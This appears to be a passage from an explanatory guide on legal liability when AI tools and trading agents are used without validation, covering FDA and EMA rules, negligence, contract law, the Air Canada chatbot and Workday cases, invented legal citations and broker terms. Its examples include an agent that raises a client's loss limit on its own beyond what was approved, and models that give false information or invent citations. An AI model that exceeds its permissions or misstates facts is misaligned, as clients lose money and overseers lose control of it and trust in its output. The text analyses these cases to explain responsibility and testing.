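Drapeau would test the person and the model together. A reviewer would qualify for one task with one version of one system by showing that they can detect known kinds of error, such as an invented reference or an altered fact. The test would measure automation bias directly, but each material update to the model would require a reassessment.

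The EMA has begun to reconsider the exclusion. *Good manufacturing practice*, its page on a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, states that the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. On the first day, experts presented evidence on guardrails, which are controls that prevent or contain a model's mistakes. The drafting group reviewed their contributions in private on the second day. The EMA had asked the experts how reliably guardrails catch invented data and whether they still work when the underlying model changes. It also asked whether any critical decisions would remain unsafe under every combination of guardrails and human oversight.

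According to Drapeau, there was no final version by 11 August, and the published draft still contained the ban. The inspectors' group planned to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026.

### Procedures that nobody reviewed

In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, the US FDA says it inspected a small Michigan company and found that it had not adequately reviewed product specifications, procedures and master production records that its owner had used AI agents to create. This broke the rule that a firm's quality unit must approve or reject such documents. The company made homeopathic products, including some labelled for shingles and genital herpes.

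The letter doesn't identify an error in any of the documents, so the violation was the missing review. The FDA also found that the company had sold its products without first validating the manufacturing process. The owner replied that she had not known the law required this because the AI agent had never told her.

The company had other problems besides AI. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. It has since stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for this work, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear every output. Earlier FDA warning letters related to AI were about whether the AI system was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

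A reviewer who read only the AI's documents might also have missed the lack of validation, because a set of procedures can look complete even when one is missing. The reviewer needs a list of required procedures taken directly from the regulations to check the documents against and find any the AI omitted.

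## Liability for acting on an unvalidated suggestion

The FDA could warn Purolea without showing that its products had hurt anyone, but a person who sues for compensation has to prove more. A negligence (harmful carelessness) claim has five elements: an act or failure to act, a duty of care towards the claimant, a breach of that duty, a loss, and a causal link between the breach and the loss. An AI's suggestion alone establishes none of them. If an agent recommends an 8% stop and the trader ignores it, the recommendation causes no loss, so nobody has a claim.

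Other rules hold someone liable for a loss however careful they were. An employer is liable when an employee drives carelessly on the job, and a manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product. A party who breaks a contract usually has to pay even if they tried hard to keep it.

Traders have no legal claim against themselves when they lose their own money, so suppose the trader is a licensed adviser who also runs the process for a paying client with $200,000 and therefore owes that client a duty of care.

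### Missing validation as evidence of breach

A missing test matters mainly because it helps the client show that the adviser was careless. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a backtest of the 8% stop takes $200 of the adviser's time. Without the test, there is a 25% chance of adopting a stop that costs the client $6,000 a year. P × L is $1,500, more than the $200 burden, so skipping the test is careless. If the agent suggests a new layout for the daily report, the expected harm is close to zero and the adviser can accept the layout untested. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the comparison explains why it is hard to excuse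 skipping a cheap check.

The client must also show that the test would have prevented the loss. A backtest would have shown that the 8% stop was the less profitable one, but it would not have prevented a loss caused by a failure of the broker's computers. The adviser would therefore not be liable for that loss, even after skipping the test.

Having bad test results can hurt a defendant more than having no test results. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, describes a lawsuit by families who accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of using a model it knew was wrong 90% of the time to deny care to elderly patients. The court has allowed the suit to continue and told UnitedHealth to disclose how the model works. The allegations are unproven, but they show why claimants look for internal test results.

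### Contracts that software makes

A loss can also come from an agent's mistaken purchase. In the United States, 49 states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law on electronic contracts. Under section 14, software on both sides can form a contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed it. An agent's purchase can therefore bind its user unless the user has legal grounds to cancel it.

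Section 10(2) lets a customer reverse a mistaken transaction if the software offered no way to prevent or correct the error, and no disclaimer can remove this right. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. But the section may not cover this example, because its wording refers to an error that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. That fits a person who types "100" into a shop's ordering bot better than a person whose own agent orders the wrong number.

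Under another part of section 10, if the two sides have agreed on a security procedure and one skips it when it would have caught the error, the other may be able to reverse the transaction. Neither provision is likely to help with shares, because UETA excludes transactions to the extent that the main American code on investment securities governs them.

The general law of mistake can apply to any contract, but its conditions are strict. In Stern and Greenwood's summary of the American version, the mistake must concern a basic assumption and have a material effect that harms the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. If the adviser's agent buys 400 shares of Alder Tools instead of 200 at the market price, the seller has no reason to suspect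 a mistake, and the purchase stands.

### What the programmer knew

*Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case, concerned a price so strange that a person would have suspected a mistake. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with software written by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, who had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the exchange had few or no other orders. In April 2017, after Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to several critical systems, ordinary orders all but disappeared. The exchange's software then closed some customers' positions and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

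The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that the trades were binding. Both sides had chosen to trade through deterministic algorithms without a final check of the terms, and the algorithms had worked as programmed. The customers had mistakenly assumed that the exchange would not fail, but this was not a mistake about the terms of the contract.

The court also considered what would follow if there had been a relevant mistake. Because software has no knowledge and the parties were unaware of the trades, the judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They found that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

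The judges considered what the programmer knew about a mistake from the time of programming until the contract was formed. A programmer who learns of a mistake after writing the algorithm, and lets the algorithm run to profit from it, can therefore lose the benefit of the trade. The judges also considered the knowledge of the person running the algorithm, who may be someone other than the programmer.

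This approach works well for a decision table, since someone chose each row, but badly for a combined run, in which the agent invents the logic as it goes. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose mental state should matter when such a system makes a contract with no human involved at the time.

Suppose the adviser tells an agent only to "find good trades" and goes to bed. The agent sees shares on offer at $1 that last traded at $100, writes in its reasoning that the seller has probably misplaced a decimal point, and buys 1,000 of them. The model's developer has never heard of the company, and the adviser set no price and was asleep during the trade. If the court considered only what the developer and the adviser knew, the seller would have no defence. But an adviser who had read the same offer and bought the shares in person might well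 lose them.

A court could avoid this by treating the agent's written reasoning as the adviser's knowledge. That would make the outcome depend on a text that may not reflect what drove the decision, and an agent that wrote less would be safer to use. The dissenting judge in *Quoine*, Lord Mance, offered a better solution. As *Algorithmic Contracts* summarises the dissent, a court could set a contract aside if the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person. That test needs no programmer, so it works equally well for a fixed rule and for an agent's improvised one. (Stock exchanges also have their own rules for cancelling clearly erroneous trades, so many such cases would never reach a court.)

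### A chatbot's careless statement

A company can be liable in negligence when its software gives a customer wrong information. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

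The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) applies the test for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that somebody reasonably relies on. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, the chatbot's answer was misleading, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute. The damages were C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the C$979.48 the flights would have cost at the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

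Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether a customer got the information from the chatbot or from an ordinary page.

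Rivers found a breach without evidence of how Air Canada had tested the chatbot. The airline had not explained what kind of system the chatbot was. A record of tests might have helped its defence, though good tests would have compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's policy pages and probably found this error. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also left open whether clear contract terms could have protected the airline, because Air Canada relied on its terms without producing them.

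### Invented citations

Lawyers who file cases invented by a model can face penalties even if their client loses nothing, because they also owe duties to the court. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had relied on ChatGPT's output without looking up each case, which would have exposed the problem in minutes.

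The number of such cases rose quickly. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed about 712 decisions worldwide by the end of December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By late November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

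New cases now seem to be declining. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure covers less than two months, and Charlotin may still find older cases. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better models and tools and doesn't consider the total large.

Reducing the number of invented cases may not reduce the number of harmful errors. Hicks describes briefs in which strong models cited real cases that a higher court had set aside, or conceded points the client did not need to give up. A free lookup tool catches invented cases, but only a careful reader notices that a real case doesn't support the argument. Using software to check for easily detected errors before filing gives the lawyer more time to look for the harder ones.

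Penalties depend on the lawyer's conduct as well as on the error. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose false citations led the judge to end the case with a ruling against the lawyer's side. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, and noted that they had got "the runaround" when they tried to collect. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, though the judge still counted this lawyer's failure to check it as a violation.

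### When the supplier answers

The company that sells an AI tool may be liable, as well as the company that uses it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used screening software from Workday. Every application failed, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, under federal laws that prohibit discrimination by an employer or "any agent" of one.

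Here "agent" has its legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf and under that person's control. Better Markets cites the law professor Deborah DeMott's view that an AI system cannot be an agent in this sense. Mobley's argument doesn't require an AI system to be an agent, because the alleged agent is Workday, a company.

In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let this part of the case continue. Her central reason, quoted in Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*, was that the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin's distinction closely follows the one between execution and decision logic. Software that applies an employer's rule, such as "reject anyone without a nursing licence", only executes. If the software instead ranks nurses by a score it worked out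 from past hires, the supplier has provided part of the decision logic and is in a weaker legal position.

Workday can object that employers do not control how its software scores people, and control is part of the legal definition of an agent. Chang replies that employers keep the right to control it, since they can switch off features, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. A principal who rarely uses such a right still has it. This reply is strongest for employers that can see which applicants the software rejected and why, and many may not be able to.

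The case could become very large. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, and Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 Lin rejected most of Workday's objections to the newest version of the claims. One of these claims is that the software may treat gaps in employment as a sign of disability. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

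Mobley's surviving claims against Workday concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. He doesn't have to prove that Workday was careless or meant to discriminate. Validation can supply the justification. Under federal law on race and sex discrimination, an employer can defend a selection method by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. A study showing that high scorers become better nurses would help, but a supplier that never tested this would have little evidence to offer.

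### The EU's new product rules

The new EU Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and therefore AI systems. A manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its defective product even if the manufacturer was not negligent.

The directive would not help the adviser's client, because it covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If dosing software recommends ten times the right amount of a drug and the patient suffers kidney damage, the patient may have a claim against the software's manufacturer. A client whose trading agent buys ten times too many shares has to rely on contract, negligence or financial regulation instead.

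Missing validation can shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer. Normally the injured person must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce, or if the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A manufacturer that skipped a legally required test could therefore have to prove that its product was not defective.

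Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates under their control. If the dosing software was safe when the hospital bought it but an update made it dangerous, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by citing the original tests. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into use, takes on the manufacturer's liability for the modified version.

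### "The AI did it by itself"

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), which added the section, summarises the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

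The section does not make anyone liable automatically. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The foreseeability argument can come close to the defence the section forbids, that the agent acted by itself. For example, a defendant cannot rely on the fact that the agent changed the loss limit by itself, but may be able to argue that no reasonable adviser would have expected the agent to be able to change it.

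Validation gives a defendant the evidence needed to use the permitted argument. An adviser who had tried 300 times to make the agent change a locked setting in a test account, and failed every time, could plausibly claim to have been surprised. Without those tests, the adviser could have been just as surprised, but the client would reply that a simple test would have revealed the danger.

### Wrong to follow, wrong to refuse

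Professionals risk liability whether they follow a wrong suggestion or dismiss a correct one. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm may send a healthy patient for a needless biopsy, and one who dismisses a correct alarm may miss a cancer. If a system raises 100 alarms and half are false, following them all harms up to 50 healthy patients, while dismissing them all misses 50 real cases. Patients in either group could sue, and by then everyone would know which alarms were correct.

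In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues tested how this affects jurors. They gave 1,334 American adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and varied what an AI system had found. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What the AI found | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% | 65% |
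| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI detected it, radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but participants judged it more harshly when the AI had been right. When the AI had made the same mistake, participants were little or no more lenient than when no AI was used, and the differences could be due to chance. Participants tended to be more lenient when told how often the system was wrong. Documented error rates can therefore help a professional who had good reason to doubt an alarm, but only if the hospital has measured them.

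The participants read short descriptions without hearing expert witnesses or debating with other jurors, so the percentages do not predict real verdicts. The experiment also covered only missed illnesses and does not show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm.

An earlier experiment outside radiology included doctors who followed wrong advice. In 2021 Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults a case in which an AI system recommended a dose of a cancer drug and the patient came to harm. When the system recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted it more favourably than those who departed from it. When it recommended an unusual dose, doctors gained no comparable protection by rejecting it.

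If these attitudes carry over to real trials, they may encourage automation bias. A doctor who expects harsher treatment for overruling a system that turns out to be correct has a reason to agree with it even when the patient's record supports a different decision. The best protection is probably a note written at the time explaining why the doctor agreed or disagreed. It takes a minute to write and lets a jury judge the decision by what the doctor knew then.

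### What a broker's terms can shift

Brokers try to settle these questions in advance by contract. In *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood tells customers who connect an agent, "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". It also says it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit these agents, and is not responsible for losses from their decisions. Its help page *Trading with your agent* calls the customer "ultimately responsible" for the agent's trades, including those the customer told it to place without asking.

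Robinhood uses the stronger phrase "solely responsible" in narrower settings. Its *Cortex Agreement* covers an assistant that fills in an order for the customer to confirm, and it makes the customer solely responsible for checking the details first. Its *AI Agent Agreement* applies to employees who tested its built-in agent before release, not to customers, and makes the tester solely responsible for all activity in the account. Testers also had to review the logic of any automation they created, even though the setting that required approval for each trade might not have been working yet.

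Such terms probably protect the broker against many claims. If the adviser connects an outside agent and tells it to buy on every crossing, Robinhood can fairly argue that the adviser should bear the loss, because the adviser wrote the rule and chose the model.

However, the terms cannot remove every duty. An American broker still has to supervise its business and control the orders it sends to the market, and section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with that Act or the rules under it. A breach of those duties doesn't automatically entitle a customer to compensation, but it can help show that the broker was careless. The terms also bind only the people who accepted them, and these may not include the adviser's client, who never signed up for the agent.

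LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) argues that questions of responsibility and supervision become immediate once an assistant carries out trades. Better Markets expects courts to hold companies to something close to strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for their agents. It points out that the law already divides responsibility among several companies in a product's supply chain, so the data provider, the developer and the company using the system each have a reason to look for faults.

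The prediction is plausible for a bank that lets an agent decide on its customers' claims, and an adviser who deploys an agent for a client is in the same position. The prediction is less helpful to customers who bring their own agent to a broker, because the principle that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it seems to make them responsible.

A broker's own agent is a harder case. In the employee terms, Robinhood says it provides the tools, skills and interface around another company's language model, but disclaims the model's output. Air Canada lost its case, although it could have described its chatbot in much the same way. Robinhood would have the advantage of written terms, but it chose the model and designed the tools, so it is better placed than any customer to test whether the agent sometimes adds a zero to an order.

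The model's developer is less directly connected to the loss, and courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties who have no contract or other close relationship. Stern and Greenwood found that many model providers' contracts place much of the liability on the companies that build agents with their models, sometimes without a cap. A company that sells a trading agent may therefore have to compensate the model's developer, instead of the other way round.

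Few of these arguments may lead to public rulings. The employee terms send disputes to arbitration under a provision of Robinhood's ordinary customer agreement, and arbitrators' decisions do not bind later courts. The facts may be easier to establish than the law, because Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. This comparison is useful to both sides, but the adviser should keep a separate record in case the two sides disagree.

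### Four versions of the same trade

The adviser runs the rule for the client with a 5% stop and a loss limit of $1,000, and buys shares at $100. In each version below, the client loses money and asks the adviser to pay.

| Version | What happens | Who probably answers | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested rule, correctly run | The agent buys 200 shares. After bad news overnight the price opens at $80, and the client loses $4,000 | Nobody; the client bears the loss | Test results for the rule, the trace, and what the adviser told the client about risk |
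| Tested rule, wrongly run | The agent misreads the stop as $97.50 and buys 400 shares. At the real stop of $95 the client loses $2,000 | The adviser, for the extra $1,000; perhaps the agent's supplier in turn | The step at which $95 became $97.50, and what the approval screen displayed |
| Untested suggestion, approved by the adviser | The adviser adopts the 8% stop, and the client earns $24,000 in a year instead of $30,000 | The adviser, for $6,000 | The approval record, and what a backtest would have revealed |
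| Untested change, made by the agent alone | The agent raises the loss limit by 10% a month for eight months. One trade then loses $2,144 | The adviser, for the extra $1,144, unless the software overrode a lock | Version history and the agent's permissions |

In the first version, the adviser did what the client had agreed to. Any strategy has some losing trades, even when the process is good. The weak point is the loss limit, which holds only if the trade closes at the stop price. If the adviser promised that no trade could lose more than $1,000, the client has a claim based on that promise, whatever the test results were.

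When the agent misreads the stop, the adviser can't return the shares, because the seller had no reason to suspect an error. The adviser also can't shift the blame to the agent, because the client hired the adviser. Whether the adviser can recover the $1,000 from the supplier depends on their contract and on the trace. If the stop file contained $97.50, the adviser probably made the mistake. If the file was correct but the approval screen clearly displayed 400 shares and a $95 stop, the adviser missed an error that a short calculation would have exposed.

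The $6,000 in the third version is the difference between what the two stops earn over 30 purchases, assuming these turn out in the same proportions as the 90 in the reserved years. Twenty never fall to either stop, four fall 5% and recover, and six fall to 8%. The 5% stop earns $30,000 (20 × $2,000 − 10 × $1,000), and the 8% stop earns $24,000 (24 × $1,250 − 6 × $1,000). The client has a good case because the adviser already had the data that would have revealed the problem.

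If the backtest had favoured the 8% stop, the client could lose the same $6,000 and have no claim for it. An adviser who ran the test would have acted reasonably, and one who skipped it could argue that testing would have led to the same decision. The two stops would have produced different trades, so the amount also depends on reconstructing what the old rule would have done, and each side would probably hire an expert to argue about it.

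In the fourth version, nobody approved the new limit. The likely breach is the adviser's earlier decision to let the agent change settings by up to 10% without approval. A court would ask whether a reasonable adviser would have foreseen that small increases could add up, and one probably would have. In California, the adviser could not argue as a defense that the agent had acted autonomously.

The answer changes if the adviser had locked the loss limit and the supplier had promised that the agent could not alter locked settings. The adviser may still have to pay the client first, but then has a claim against the supplier for breaking that promise. A version history that the agent cannot alter would show when the limit changed and whether it was locked at the time.

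Traders who use only their own money bear the loss in all four versions unless they can show that a broker or supplier was at fault.
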